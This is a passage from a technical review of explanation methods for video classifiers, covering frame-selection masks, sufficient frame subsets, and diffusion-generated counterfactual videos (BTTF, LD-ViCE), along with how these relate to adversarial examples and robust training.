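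The masks also don't separate noun evidence from verb evidence as cleanly as their names suggest. On 200 EGTEA clips, Vasu and colleagues compared how strongly each output influenced each mask at the end of the search. For the appearance mask, the verb's gradient was typically 0.85 times the noun's, and for the motion mask, the noun's gradient was typically 1.23 times the verb's. With perfect separation, both ratios would be zero. Separate outputs still seem to help somewhat, since merging the two objectives in a smaller test reduced the share of labels that changed without the selected frames from 66% to 62%.

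Each class in Something-Something V2 describes a whole action instead of having a separate verb and noun. For this dataset, Vasu and colleagues reward the motion mask for following optical flow, which favours frames with more movement. On 50 clips, the mask's correlation with the amount of flow was 0.37 with this reward and −0.21 without it. A mask that highlights moving frames may therefore partly reflect the reward rather than what the classifier uses.

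The size of the mask also varies between their experiments. With the flow reward, the mask kept 67.1% of frames in this 50-clip test, and the label stayed the same in 47% of clips. In the main results for the same classifier, those figures were 22.1% and 13%. Different samples of clips could explain some of this, but the gap is large enough to make the Something-Something results hard to rely on. Vasu and colleagues also warn that a small area under the curve isn't enough on its own. With a very weak separation penalty, the area fell almost to zero because the motion mask had nearly vanished, and the label stayed the same in only 4% of clips.

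Vasu and colleagues suggest using the masks to find possible shortcuts. For five clips labelled "wash", the motion mask kept an average of 0.8 frames out of eight, while the classifier's average confidence was about 90%. The classifier may recognise washing from a sink and running water, but five clips are too few to establish this. They propose freezing each clip on its most informative frame to see whether the classifier still gives it the same label.

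### Several sufficient subsets

In the waving example, either wave alone satisfies the search, so one mask per clip would miss half of the evidence. Wijayasingha looks for several non-overlapping sets of frames, each sufficient on its own. The method adapts an earlier one used on text, images and genetic data.

The condition concerns the probability of the label as well as which label wins. If $p(x)$ is the classifier's probability for its original label, a subset $A$ counts as sufficient when

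$$\frac{p(x)-p(x_A)}{p(x)} \le \tau$$

With the threshold $\tau$ at 0.1, the condition allows a probability of 0.90 to fall to 0.81. It also allows the probability to rise, which makes the left side negative. The condition doesn't quite guarantee that the label stays the same, because a probability of 0.52 may fall to 0.47, and another class could then have the highest probability.

The backward search starts with all 16 frames, tries removing each one in turn, and discards the frame whose removal leaves the highest probability. It then repeats this with the remaining frames. Forward-fill replaces each missing frame with a copy of the closest earlier frame that is still there, or the closest later one if there is none. The order of removal ranks the frames from least to most important. The program then starts from the frames that lasted longest and adds others in reverse order of removal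 until the subset meets the threshold.

To find another subset, the program removes all the frames in the first and searches again among the rest. It stops when the remaining frames no longer preserve the decision. Working backwards accounts for interactions between frames, since each trial keeps all the frames that haven't been eliminated. Fully ranking 16 frames takes 135 runs of the classifier.

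The search doesn't try every combination, so a smaller subset could exist. Wijayasingha describes the collection as complete, meaning that no frames outside it would preserve the decision. This seems too strong, because removing a frame can raise the probability, so a few of the remaining frames may preserve the decision even if all of them together don't. The collection also omits subsets that share frames.

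Wijayasingha tested two classifiers on UCF101 and two on six clips per class from Something-Something V2. The results below are for a threshold of 0.1.

| Classifier and dataset | Frames per subset | Accuracy with subsets | Accuracy with all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC3-18, UCF101 | 1.1 of 16 | 84% | 85% |
| R3D-18, UCF101 | 3.4 of 16 | 81% | 81% |
| V-JEPA 2, Something-Something V2 | 3.4 of 16 | 68% | 67% |
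| TimeSformer, Something-Something V2 | 2.8 of 8 | 48% | 48% |

Some of these figures need checking. Wijayasingha reports identical frame counts for R3D-18 and V-JEPA 2 at all six thresholds, although they are different networks tested on different datasets. Wijayasingha also states that most subsets on UCF101 contained a single frame, which fits the counts for MC3-18 much better than those for R3D-18, so the R3D-18 counts may be a copying error. In another table, comparing how well eight methods preserve the label's probability, the rows for V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer match to four decimal places in every column. At least one of those rows is almost certainly wrong, so the table can't support a conclusion about both classifiers.

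A separate comparison, which doesn't have this problem, adds frames in order of importance and averages the probability of the label along the way. For V-JEPA 2, this average was 0.78 with Wijayasingha's ranking and 0.57 with a random one; for TimeSformer, the averages were 0.66 and 0.46. Wijayasingha's ranking has a built-in advantage because the search that produced it maximises the same probability. The result shows that the search works, but not that its subsets make more sense to people.

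V-JEPA 2 averaged 3.6 non-overlapping subsets of frames per clip, compared with 1.9 for TimeSformer, and was also more accurate. Wijayasingha suggests that classifiers with several independent sources of evidence may be more robust. But V-JEPA 2 also takes twice as many frames as TimeSformer, which leaves room for more non-overlapping subsets.

Individual subsets of frames can make errors easier to understand. MC3-18 got only 20% of "handstand walking" clips right and often labelled them "handstand push-up". Its subsets for push-ups were mostly single frames, which fell into groups by how far the arms were extended. Many frames of someone walking on their hands would fit those groups, so the classifier may be relying too little on movement to tell the two apart.

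### Events that never happened

A selection of frames can sometimes serve as a counterfactual by itself. In one of Wijayasingha's clips, a person pretends to put an object into a backpack and then takes it back out. V-JEPA 2 labelled this as "stuffing something into something", apparently because of the early frames. With only a subset of frames chosen for the correct label, including one in which the person takes the object back, the probability of "pretending" rose from 0.09 to 0.91. The edit only selected and froze real frames.

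Removing or freezing frames cannot add an event that is missing from the video. If the person in a video never takes an object out of a backpack, no choice of frames can show that doing so would change the classifier's label. A generated counterfactual video can show the person taking the object out. It can also replace a movement with a different one, whereas freezing can only stop the movement.

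In the clip with two waves, a viewer could easily conclude from a generated video that the classifier needs both waves, because any counterfactual without the label "waving" has to remove both. Freezing each wave separately shows that either one is enough.

The same test could help when a counterfactual video changes many things at once. In a "sad" version of the "angry" clip, the brows and mouth may move differently throughout. Freezing one stretch at a time would show which stretches the new label depends on, and freezing the same stretches in the original would help show whether the freeze itself affects the classifier.

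## How counterfactual videos are generated

A method has to generate new frames to show an event that is not in the original clip. BTTF and LD-ViCE both do this, using feedback from the target classifier to decide what to change. Wang and colleagues presented BTTF, short for "Back to the Feature", at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Varshney and colleagues published LD-ViCE in 2025 and have since revised it. They point out that earlier video generators for heart ultrasound and fake news took a text prompt or a clinical value as input, and that the classifier ran only on the finished video. A video made that way shows what the generator associates with a label, which may differ from what the classifier responds to.

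### Why the image recipe fails on video

The usual method for images adds noise to the original until about halfway through the noising process, then uses the classifier's gradient to guide the denoising. Wang and colleagues tried three versions of this method on Shape-Moving, their synthetic dataset in which the class is the direction an object moves. One version treats each frame as a separate image. The other two denoise all the frames together, one starting from a half-noised clip and the other from pure noise.

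| Method | Flip rate | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 160 | 2,072 |
| Half-noised video | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 145 | 1,796 |
| Full-noise video | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 68 | 682 |
| BTTF | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 27 | 250 |

Editing the frames separately rarely produced the target label. The flip rate was 0.28, about what a classifier choosing at random among the four directions would give. To make the object move left, an edit has to place it slightly further left in each frame than in the one before, but separate denoising runs are not coordinated across frames. They also fill in fine detail differently in each frame, so the clip flickers.

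Starting from a half-noised video changed every label, but the FVD was nearly as bad as when frames were generated separately. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the starting point, which leaves little room for coherent changes in movement. The classifier must therefore have responded to something other than a realistic new movement.

A half-noised clip still contains its motion because averaging over a large object's pixels removes most of the noise. Suppose a white square of 10 by 10 pixels moves across a black background, with noise mixed in so that $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$. Each white pixel then has an average value of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so a single pixel is a poor guide to where the square is. Averaging over the square's 100 pixels reduces the standard deviation to 0.071, a tenth of the signal, which leaves the square's position clear in every frame and its path clear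 across frames. The signal falls to the level of the noise in this average only when $\bar\alpha_t$ drops to about 0.01. Fine texture disappears much sooner because it has no large area to average over. The numbers differ for a generator that works on latents, but large objects should still survive more noise than small details.

Experiments with video generators also support this. *VideoJAM* (2025) describes adding noise to real clips to match step 20, 60 or 80 of generation, counting from pure noise, and then letting the generator finish them. Restarting from step 20 changed the whole video, while restarting from step 60 kept the coarse motion and structure, although the appearance could still change.

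Baherwani, Ren and Shrivastava (2025), in *Characterizing Motion Encoding in Video Diffusion Timesteps*, measured this more systematically on 76 videos and three generators. For each video, they recovered a starting noise from which the generator could reproduce it. They then ran the generator again, but for some of the 1,000 steps they used a prompt that named a different subject and described the same motion. The earlier they introduced this prompt, the more the optical flow departed from the original. The boundary between steps that mainly set motion and steps that mainly set appearance was at around 700 to 900, where 1,000 is pure noise. A half-noised clip starts at 500, well into the steps that mainly set appearance. A classifier's gradient might behave somewhat differently from a change of prompt, but it would have to work against the same tendency.

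Motion seems to settle even earlier in Wan2.1, which belongs to the family of generators that BTTF uses. In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a text-to-video version a prompt about a basketball falling and bouncing, and tracked which regions of each frame drew on the word "basketball". At step 3 of 50, each frame had several candidate positions for the ball. By step 5 only one remained, and by step 7 the whole path was clear. Once the position had settled in a few frames, the other frames tended to follow. This may be another reason late guidance has trouble moving an object, since the neighbouring frames all pull it towards its old path.

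Starting from pure noise lets the motion change, and it lowered FVD from 1,796 to 682 on the moving shapes. However, pure noise contains no information about the original clip, so any resemblance to the clip must come from another source.

BTTF has by far the lowest FID and FVD of the four methods. It ties on SSIM with the half-noised version, which has a better LPIPS, and two of the other methods have a slightly higher flip rate. Wang and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the results when they claim that BTTF clearly beats the others on most measures. The comparison also can't show which part of BTTF improved the scores, because BTTF differs from the full-noise version in several ways.

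### BTTF: a search over starting noise

BTTF searches for a starting noise that the generator's ordinary denoising turns into a video with the target label, instead of steering the denoising.

The generator, Wan-I2V, is a diffusion model that takes an image and produces a video beginning with it. The model receives the image both as a latent placed alongside the noise and as features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Its sampler is deterministic, meaning it adds no randomness after the starting noise. For a given first frame, each starting noise therefore produces exactly one video, and changing the noise changes how the video continues.

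Let $x$ be the original video, $x_1$ its first frame and $z_T$ the starting noise. Let $h_n(z_T, x_1)$ be the latent that the generator reaches in $n$ denoising steps. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns a video into a latent, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns a latent into a video.

The first stage, inversion, looks for noise that leads back to the original. It starts from random noise and adjusts it repeatedly to reduce

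$$\mathcal{L}_I = \lVert h_1(z_T, x_1) - \mathcal{E}(x) \rVert_1$$

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the generated latent and the original's. This stage uses only one denoising step, so the reconstruction is probably rough, but the search for a new label then begins near the original.

The second stage continues to adjust the same noise. The program decodes the generated latent into a video $x' = \mathcal{D}(h_n(z_T, x_1))$, runs the target classifier on it, and reduces

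$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log p_{y'}(x') + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_S(x', x), \qquad \lambda = 100{,}000$$

where $p_{y'}(x')$ is the classifier's probability for the target class. The gradient passes back through the classifier, the decoder and every denoising step to the noise, whereas ordinary guidance changes the latent during denoising.

The second term is a style loss, which compares the colours of the two videos frame by frame:

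$$\mathcal{L}_S(x', x) = \frac{1}{N_f C^2}\sum_{t=1}^{N_f} \lVert G(x'_t) - G(x_t) \rVert_F^2$$

Here $N_f$ is the number of frames, $C$ is 3 for the three colours, and $G$ is a Gram matrix, which for a colour frame is a 3 × 3 table. Each entry is the product of two colour values, such as red and green, summed over every pixel. The squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in the two tables.

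For the white square on black, every entry is 100 regardless of the square's position, and 0 if the square is absent. Showing the square at half brightness in two places reduces the entries to 50, so the style loss penalises the faint double images that a plain pixel distance favours.

This style loss captures less than the term "style" implies. Gram matrices come from work on texture and artistic style, which computes them from many features of a neural network. Here they are computed from three raw colours, so the table has only six different numbers per frame, and scrambling all the pixels of a frame would leave them unchanged. Still, in the example Wang and colleagues show, removing the style loss severely damaged the picture. Perhaps without it the search drifts towards extreme colours that the classifier happens to respond to.

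The style loss also limits what BTTF can explain. It compares each frame with the corresponding original frame, so it discourages a flash, a darker room or a change in the colour of someone's clothes. If the classifier relies on such a feature, BTTF will tend to change the label in another way.

### From one denoising step to fifteen

A gradient can vanish as it passes back through many denoising steps. If each step reduced it to 70% of its size, less than 0.5% would remain after 15 steps. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why BTTF still works. One is that each step subtracts predicted noise from the current latent, so part of the gradient can pass through the subtraction without shrinking much.

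The other is a gradual increase in the number of denoising steps. The second stage begins with one step and adjusts the noise 100 times. It then makes 100 more adjustments with two steps, and so on up to 15. Each round starts from noise that already worked reasonably well with one fewer step.

The full schedule has 1,500 adjustments and runs the denoising network 12,000 times, compared with 22,500 if every adjustment used 15 steps. Even so, Wang and colleagues report that a four-second video takes about two hours, or roughly five seconds per adjustment, on an 80 GB A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, a single processor would need about 650 days to generate one counterfactual for each of the 7,847 test clips in the facial expression dataset that Varshney and colleagues used.

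The published algorithm keeps searching after the label flips because cross-entropy continues to fall as the target probability rises from 0.5 to 0.98. This would explain why BTTF's videos often lie well past the decision boundary. Stopping at the first video with the target label, or going back to it afterwards, might give a closer counterfactual with less computation.

Wang and colleagues tested BTTF on three datasets, with a separately trained classifier for each.

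| | Shape-Moving | MEAD | NTU RGB+D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | One moving object | Facial emotions | Human actions |
| Classes | 4 | 8 | 60 |
| Frames per clip | 65, at 16 per second | 33, at 8 per second | 33, at 8 per second |
| Classifier accuracy | 100% | 98.9% | 54.2% |
| Extra training data for the generator | Shape-Moving | CelebV-Text | NTU RGB+D |
| Inversion adjustments | 0 | 40 | 0 to 40, set by hand |

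The action classifier is much less accurate than the other two and mislabels almost half of its clips. Wang and colleagues trained it to resist adversarial examples, which often reduces accuracy somewhat. Because the classifier makes so many errors, an odd-looking counterfactual may accurately reflect how it behaves.

Before running BTTF, the researchers adapted the generator to each kind of video with LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For faces, they used CelebV-Text, a larger collection of face videos. For the other two datasets, they used the classifier's own training clips. This adaptation makes the generated videos resemble the kind of footage being classified, but explaining a new classifier first requires suitable videos and another round of training.

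A video generator trained on realistic data can still produce unrealistic movement. Li, Wang and colleagues show four videos from the basketball prompt, and in three of them the ball bounces in mid-air, floats or suddenly freezes. BTTF's generator may do better because it is given a real first frame and has had extra training. But the search adjusts the starting noise to get the desired classification, and neither loss keeps that noise similar to the random noise the generator was trained on. A strange movement in a counterfactual video could therefore be the generator's mistake, even if it affects the classifier's output.

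### What keeps a BTTF video close to the original

BTTF's second stage, the search for the new label, does not directly measure distance from the original video. Wachter and colleagues' formula includes a distance term $d(x, x')$, and Augustin and colleagues' diffusion method penalises the sum of absolute pixel differences throughout the search. BTTF compares the generated video with the original in detail only during inversion, before the search begins. During the search, only the first frame and the colour statistics tie the new video to the original.

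Inversion can still help, because an optimiser that starts near the original may reach the target class before it has moved far. In the "salute" clip, for example, the actor took an unnecessary step to the right when Wang and colleagues left inversion out. But the second stage can make 1,500 adjustments with nothing to keep the video close to the original. The match from the first stage may also weaken before the classifier's gradient changes anything, because the same noise gives a somewhat different video with 15 denoising steps than with one.

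For Shape-Moving, Wang and colleagues used no inversion, so the search began from random noise. The object starts in the right place and keeps roughly the right colours, but nothing in the losses ties its speed or path to the original. If it moved down slowly, a counterfactual in which it moves left quickly satisfies the losses as well as one in which it moves left slowly. The SSIM of 0.95 doesn't show whether the motion stayed close to the original, because a small object can take a very different path while most of the picture stays the same.

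In the slope example, each restriction on the edit led to a different nearest clip. BTTF returns one successful video reachable from its starting noise, without solving for any of these nearest clips. Running it several times with different noise would show which changes appear in every result and which are accidents of the search, but each run takes another two hours.

### LD-ViCE: guiding a partly noised clip

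LD-ViCE follows the image method more closely. It generates video with CogVideoX, a text-to-video diffusion model. Varshney and colleagues encode the original clip as a latent, add noise over $T$ steps, and then remove it over the same number of steps with guidance from the target model. They chose 15 steps after finding that fewer steps left more labels unchanged. They don't give the length of the full noise schedule, so it's unclear how much of the original remains in the noisiest latent.

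At each step $t$, the denoising network predicts the noise in the current latent $z_t$. From this prediction, the sampler computes a slightly cleaner latent $\tilde z_{t-1}$ and a rough estimate $v_t$ of the finished, noise-free latent. The decoder turns $v_t$ into a video that the target model can process. The program then works out how $v_t$ should change to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}$, and moves the next latent in that direction:

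$$g_t = \nabla_{v_t}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(\mathcal{D}(v_t)),\,y'\bigr), \qquad r_t = \sqrt{1/\bar\alpha_t - 1}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \tilde z_{t-1} - \lambda_c\,r_t\,g_t$$

The loss is cross-entropy for classes and squared error for the heart ultrasounds. The number $\lambda_c$ sets the strength of the guidance, and Varshney and colleagues chose 20 for faces and 0.1 for ultrasounds. The factor $r_t$ is 1 when signal and noise are equal, about 0.33 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9, and about 0.1 when it is 0.99. The same gradient therefore changes the clip most while it is noisy, and less as it becomes clear.

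The gradient stops at $v_t$, so it passes through the target model and the decoder but not through the denoising network, which saves a great deal of computation. LD-ViCE needs 15 guided steps and took seven seconds for a heart ultrasound on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics processor. This is about a thousand times faster than BTTF, but the comparison isn't fair because the ultrasound clips have 16 frames of only 112 by 112 pixels and the two methods use different generators and processors.

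LD-ViCE's update has no distance term either. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* presents a similar method for images, with a gradient that pulls each step back towards the original, but LD-ViCE instead relies on partial noising to preserve the clip. So although both video methods are meant to make minimal edits, neither directly minimises the size of the change while searching for the new label.

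Encoding and decoding also change the video, even without guidance. CogVideoX's encoder and decoder weren't trained on medical data, and they lose fine detail in heart ultrasounds. Varshney and colleagues measured an FVD of 412 between the counterfactuals and the original clips, but only 47 between the counterfactuals and clips that had only been encoded and decoded. Most of the measured difference therefore came from compression. The lost detail also affected the target model, whose accuracy dropped on the reconstructed clips. When an explanation depends on a small edit, it helps to run the classifier on an unguided reconstruction as well, to check that compression alone doesn't change the label.

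### Restoring the original pixels

To find the changes that the guidance caused, LD-ViCE's refinement step compares the guided video with an unguided one, $x^{\text{den}}$, which the program generates from the same noisy latent and random seed. For each pixel $p$ in each frame, it adds up the absolute differences between the two videos over the three colours:

$$\Delta_p = \sum_{c=1}^{3}\bigl|x'_{p,c} - x^{\text{den}}_{p,c}\bigr|$$

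Where $\Delta_p$ is above a threshold, the refined video keeps the guided pixel. Everywhere else, it uses the pixel from the original clip.

Suppose a grey pixel has the value 0.50 in all three colours, and the unguided video has 0.53 there. If the guided video has 0.55, then $\Delta_p$ is 0.06. With a threshold of 0.10, the program restores the original 0.50. If the guided video has 0.58, then $\Delta_p$ is 0.15 and the pixel stays at 0.58. Guidance accounts for 0.05 of the 0.08 change from the original, and encoding and denoising account for the other 0.03. The mask can limit where the generator's side effects appear, but it doesn't remove them from the pixels it keeps from the guided video.

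Varshney and colleagues tried several thresholds on the facial expressions.

| Threshold | Flip rate | SSIM | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 1.00 | 0.83 | 28.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 47.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 57.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 44.7 |
| 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 32.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 19.8 |

At most thresholds, refinement made FVD worse, probably because the mask treats each pixel in each frame separately. A patch of cheek can come from the generated video in one frame and the original in the next, and if the two differ slightly in brightness or sharpness, the patch flickers. At a threshold of 0.10, refinement restores so much of the original that the flicker matters less.

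Higher thresholds lower the flip rate because the mask is applied after the search, when guidance can no longer compensate for the pixels that the mask restores. Guo and colleagues' image method applies its mask at every denoising step, so guidance can strengthen the edit inside the permitted region. A simpler improvement would be to use the highest threshold that preserves the target label for each clip. This takes only a few extra classifier runs, and since nearly every clip keeps the target label at a threshold of 0.01, very few would be left without a usable threshold.

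### Which changes each method can make

| | BTTF | LD-ViCE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Noise, adjusted by inversion in some runs | The original clip with noise added |
| What the search adjusts | The starting noise, 1,500 times | The latent, once in each of 15 steps |
| What it keeps | The first frame and roughly the colours | Layout and coarse motion |
| Text prompt | The same for every class | Names the target class, or empty |
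| Reported time | About 2 hours for 4 seconds of video | 7 seconds for 2 seconds of ultrasound |

BTTF can replace one action with a quite different one. Wang and colleagues show a clip of hand waving changed into taking a selfie, pointing at something and staggering. Because the first frame stays fixed, the method works best when the original action starts from a neutral pose.

LD-ViCE can change the first frame as well as later ones. Its "sad" faces have lowered mouth corners and redder eyes and noses, and the redness can be present from the first frame. It can also make small changes to movement. For example, a realistic edit that lowers the ejection fraction from 55% to 35% has to make the heart walls move less. This means moving an edge by a few pixels, which is far easier in a partly noised clip than reversing an object's direction.

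Generating new events seems to be harder. Varshney and colleagues tried to turn "bending something so that it deforms" into "bending something until it breaks". In one of their two examples, a break appeared in the middle of a straw. In the other, the fold only became brighter and more deformed. When they tried to make a container overflow, the liquid seemed to rise but did not spill. VideoMAE, the action classifier, still often gave such videos the target label with high confidence.

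Varshney and colleagues suggest that the classifier may rely on the background or on dataset biases, and they also cite the great variety of objects and actions. The partly noised starting point could be another cause. If the latent still strongly encodes a straw that bends and stays whole, the guidance can raise the classifier's score more easily through a small change than by creating a break. BTTF could help test this by generating a new ending from the same first frame. If its straw also stayed whole while the label changed, the classifier would be the more likely explanation.

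Neither group has run the other's method on its own data. The closest test is the half-noised version in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which, like LD-ViCE, uses a video classifier's gradients from a partly noised start. It changed every label on the moving shapes but didn't produce realistic movement. LD-ViCE might not give exactly the same result, since its guidance and amount of noise could differ. Its own tests used faces, hearts and actions, where the appearance of a frame also provides evidence, so they can't show how it would handle a class that depends only on the direction of movement.

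### Prompts and other outside influences

Both generators accept a text prompt, which can undermine the explanation. A text-to-video model has learned from captions what a sad face looks like, so if the prompt describes one, the model may generate lowered mouth corners whether or not the classifier responds to them.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the same prompt for every class, both when they adapt the generator and when they search for a counterfactual. For the moving shapes, the prompt is "This is a synthetic video". Information about the target class can then come only from the classifier. The generator still affects the result through the movements it learned from its training videos, because the search can choose only among videos the generator can produce.

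In LD-ViCE's main version, the prompt describes the setting and the target. For a clip of a social scene, it might describe a daily life scenario "with a happy expression". For the ultrasounds, it includes the target ejection fraction as a number. Varshney and colleagues keep the text weight low, at 1.0, so that the target model has more influence.

LD-ViCE's average results hardly changed when it was run with an empty prompt. On the faces, the flip rate and SSIM were the same with or without the class name, while FVD was 28.1 with it and 29.3 without. On the ultrasounds, the average error was the same either way. The classifier's gradient was evidently enough to change the labels.

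The two prompts could produce different edits even though their average scores are equal. With "sad" in the prompt, the generator might add tears, while without it, the classifier's gradient might lower the brows. Comparing the two videos for each clip would show whether the edits differ. Another check would be to name the target class in the prompt, switch off the classifier's guidance, and count how many labels change. The empty prompt barely reduces quality, so it seems the better default for explaining a classifier.

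Other safeguards can also bring in outside information. Augustin and colleagues use a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, to make the guidance less noisy. Wang and colleagues object that the resulting edits depend partly on this second classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* avoids using one by comparing the target classifier's gradient with the direction in which the generator itself would move for the named class. It discards the gradient in any patch of the image where the two directions differ greatly. This removes some meaningless changes, but it could also hide a real weakness in the target classifier. If that classifier recognised "sad" partly from a grey wall, the generator would probably not associate the wall with sadness, and the filter could remove the edit that would have exposed the problem.

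Prompts can also reflect how things in a scene affect each other. *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) bases its prompts on a causal graph, to make plausible edits to a scene rather than to explain a classifier.

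## Counterfactuals and adversarial examples in video

Wachter and colleagues generate counterfactuals by searching for the nearest input with a different label, and an adversarial attack can be described the same way. An attack can change a clip's label from "angry" to "sad" by altering every pixel by an amount too small to see. By most measures of distance, the altered clip is closer to the original than a clip that gets the new label because the brows move, so it is a better solution to the search. But a person who compares it with the original sees no difference, and learns only that the classifier is fragile.

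### Where the line falls

Timo Freiesleben (2022) describes two differences between counterfactuals and adversarial examples in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual's new label can be right or wrong. A counterfactual should also be as close to the original as possible, whereas an attacker can accept a larger change if it causes the misclassification.

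The label criterion works for the "salute" clip that became "cheer". The actor raises both arms, so the new label is correct and the clip is not an adversarial example. In the "kicking" clips, people step backwards and nobody kicks. The label is wrong, so these clips are adversarial examples as well as counterfactuals, yet they revealed more about the classifier than the "cheer" clip did. A generated video may also have no clear true label. Anyone can see which way a shape moves, but a generated ultrasound shows no real patient, so a cardiologist could only estimate the ejection fraction from the picture.

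Wang and colleagues describe adversarial changes as usually noisy and impossible for a person to act on, and counterfactual changes as semantically meaningful. Under this distinction, the invisible pattern on the angry face doesn't count as a counterfactual change. But some meaningful changes are also hard to see, such as a wave that starts one frame later.

A plausible clip can still be an adversarial example. Hwang and colleagues tested an attack that changes only the overall colour of each frame, as an unsteady lamp might. Four networks had classified all the clips correctly before the attack, but afterwards each got only between 29% and 37% right. A camera could record such a clip, although the flicker has nothing to do with the action.

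An edit should probably count as an explanation if a viewer can say what changed and that change is what altered the label. The backward step seems to meet both conditions, the invisible pattern does not, and a visible flicker could meet them as evidence of a real weakness. The second condition is much harder to check than the first, because an edit can combine a visible change with an invisible one.

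### An attack with better scores

Wang and colleagues compared BTTF with a standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), on their emotion classifier. PGD changes the pixels directly. At each step, it computes how the classifier's loss depends on each pixel value and adjusts the clip slightly towards the desired label. If the total change exceeds a set limit, PGD scales it back before the next step.

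| | PGD attack | BTTF |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SSIM | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| LPIPS | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| FID | 0.68 | 19.03 |
| FVD | 0.53 | 275.44 |

The attack has the better score on every measure, but its changes look like noise. BTTF's clips show a face moving differently.

This result follows from how the scores work. All of them except the flip rate compare the new videos with the originals. Exact copies of the originals would have an SSIM of 1 and a score of 0 on the other three, and would fail only on flip rate. The attack produces videos that are very close to copies. FID and FVD normally measure realism, but when the originals are the reference, they also improve as the videos change less. Wang and colleagues conclude that fair evaluation of counterfactual videos remains an open problem.

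The comparison also leaves open whether BTTF's edits sway the classifier partly through changes that viewers can't see. Its search uses gradients from the same classifier that PGD fooled with nearly invisible changes, and it adjusts the starting noise up to 1,500 times. Wang and colleagues argue that searching through the generator produces coherent changes instead of meaningless noise. The faces they show support this for the visible part of the edit. But neither of BTTF's losses prevents a faint pattern from appearing on the cheeks while the brows drop, and a viewer would naturally assume that the brows alone changed the classifier's prediction.

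LD-ViCE may be more prone to this problem because it adds the classifier's gradient directly to the latent. The last addition is decoded without another pass through the denoising network, which might have removed an unnatural pattern. Although this addition is small, it may be enough to change a fragile classifier's prediction.

### Robust classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested how fragile their classifiers were by attacking the test clips with ten steps of PGD. They limited the L2 norm of the total change (the square root of the summed squared changes) to 20. Robust accuracy is the share of clips that a classifier still labels correctly under this attack. The last column below gives the average change per pixel value if the attack uses the full limit and spreads it evenly, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

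| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change per value, in brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving shapes | 100% | 28.8% | 2.3 |
| Emotions | 98.9% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Actions | 54.2% | 35.8% | 1.6 |

The attack caused the emotion classifier to misclassify every clip. The action classifier, the only one that Wang and colleagues trained to resist attacks, was still right on about two thirds of the clips it had classified correctly before the attack. The three figures aren't strictly comparable, because the same limit on total change allows a larger change to each pixel value in a clip with fewer pixels.

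Robust training alters the training clips with an adversarial attack during training and teaches the classifier to label the altered clips correctly. Each step of the attack needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a ten-step attack would make training take roughly eleven times as long. Robust training can also lower accuracy on unaltered clips, but without a normally trained version of the action classifier, it's impossible to say how much of the classifier's 46% error rate comes from robust training.

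Robust training helps explanations because small, meaningless changes no longer alter the classifier's output so easily. Earlier research found that attacks on robustly trained image classifiers produce changes that people can recognise, and some early counterfactual methods relied on this instead of a generator. Wang and colleagues know of no study showing that this works for video. In their example with a robust action classifier, PGD still produced noise, again with higher confidence and a higher SSIM than BTTF. The classifier may not have been robust enough, since attacks still changed a third of its correct answers.

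Robust training also does little to help someone audit a classifier already in use, because it produces a different classifier, which may have learned different shortcuts.

### Faint changes in the LD-ViCE videos

LD-ViCE's results on heart ultrasounds look almost perfect. Varshney and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 1.00 between the target ejection fractions and the model's predictions for the counterfactuals. With $y'_i$ as the target for clip $i$, $\hat y_i$ as the prediction and $\bar y$ as the average target,

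$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y'_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y'_i-\bar y)^2}$$

so a value of 0 means doing no better than hitting the average target every time. An earlier diffusion method for heart ultrasounds reached between 0.64 and 0.93, depending on the version.

These scores probably come from different tests. Varshney and colleagues took the earlier figures from the original publication, and the errors imply that the targets there had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, compared with about 11 for LD-ViCE. The earlier method also worked without feedback from the model, while LD-ViCE used the gradients of the same model that scored its results. LD-ViCE's advantage therefore shows that its guidance is effective at optimising the model's output, but not that the hearts look more like hearts with the target ejection fraction.

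The refinement step gives some evidence about what the guidance changed. It restores the original pixels wherever the guided video differs from an unguided one by less than a threshold. On the ultrasounds, even the lowest threshold had a large effect.

| Threshold | $R^2$ | Average error, percentage points | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 0.84 |
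| 0.02 | 0.86 | 3.07 | 0.89 |
| 0.03 | 0.73 | 4.34 | 0.91 |
| 0.04 | 0.57 | 5.57 | 0.93 |

The threshold applies to the sum of the differences in three colours. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, pixels below a threshold of 0.01 changed by an average of less than one brightness level per colour, which is too little to see. Yet restoring those pixels made the average error six times as large. One would expect this if faint, widespread changes helped the videos reach their targets, as they do in an adversarial example.

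There are more innocent explanations. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that the mask also removes changes that matter to the classifier. A meaningful change can also be faint. For example, when a heart wall moves by a fraction of a pixel, the brightness along its edge changes only slightly.

The mask puts back the original pixel, not the unguided one, and the two can differ by much more than the threshold because the generator's encoder loses fine detail. The heart model responds to that detail, so restoring patches of it might itself pull the prediction away from the target.

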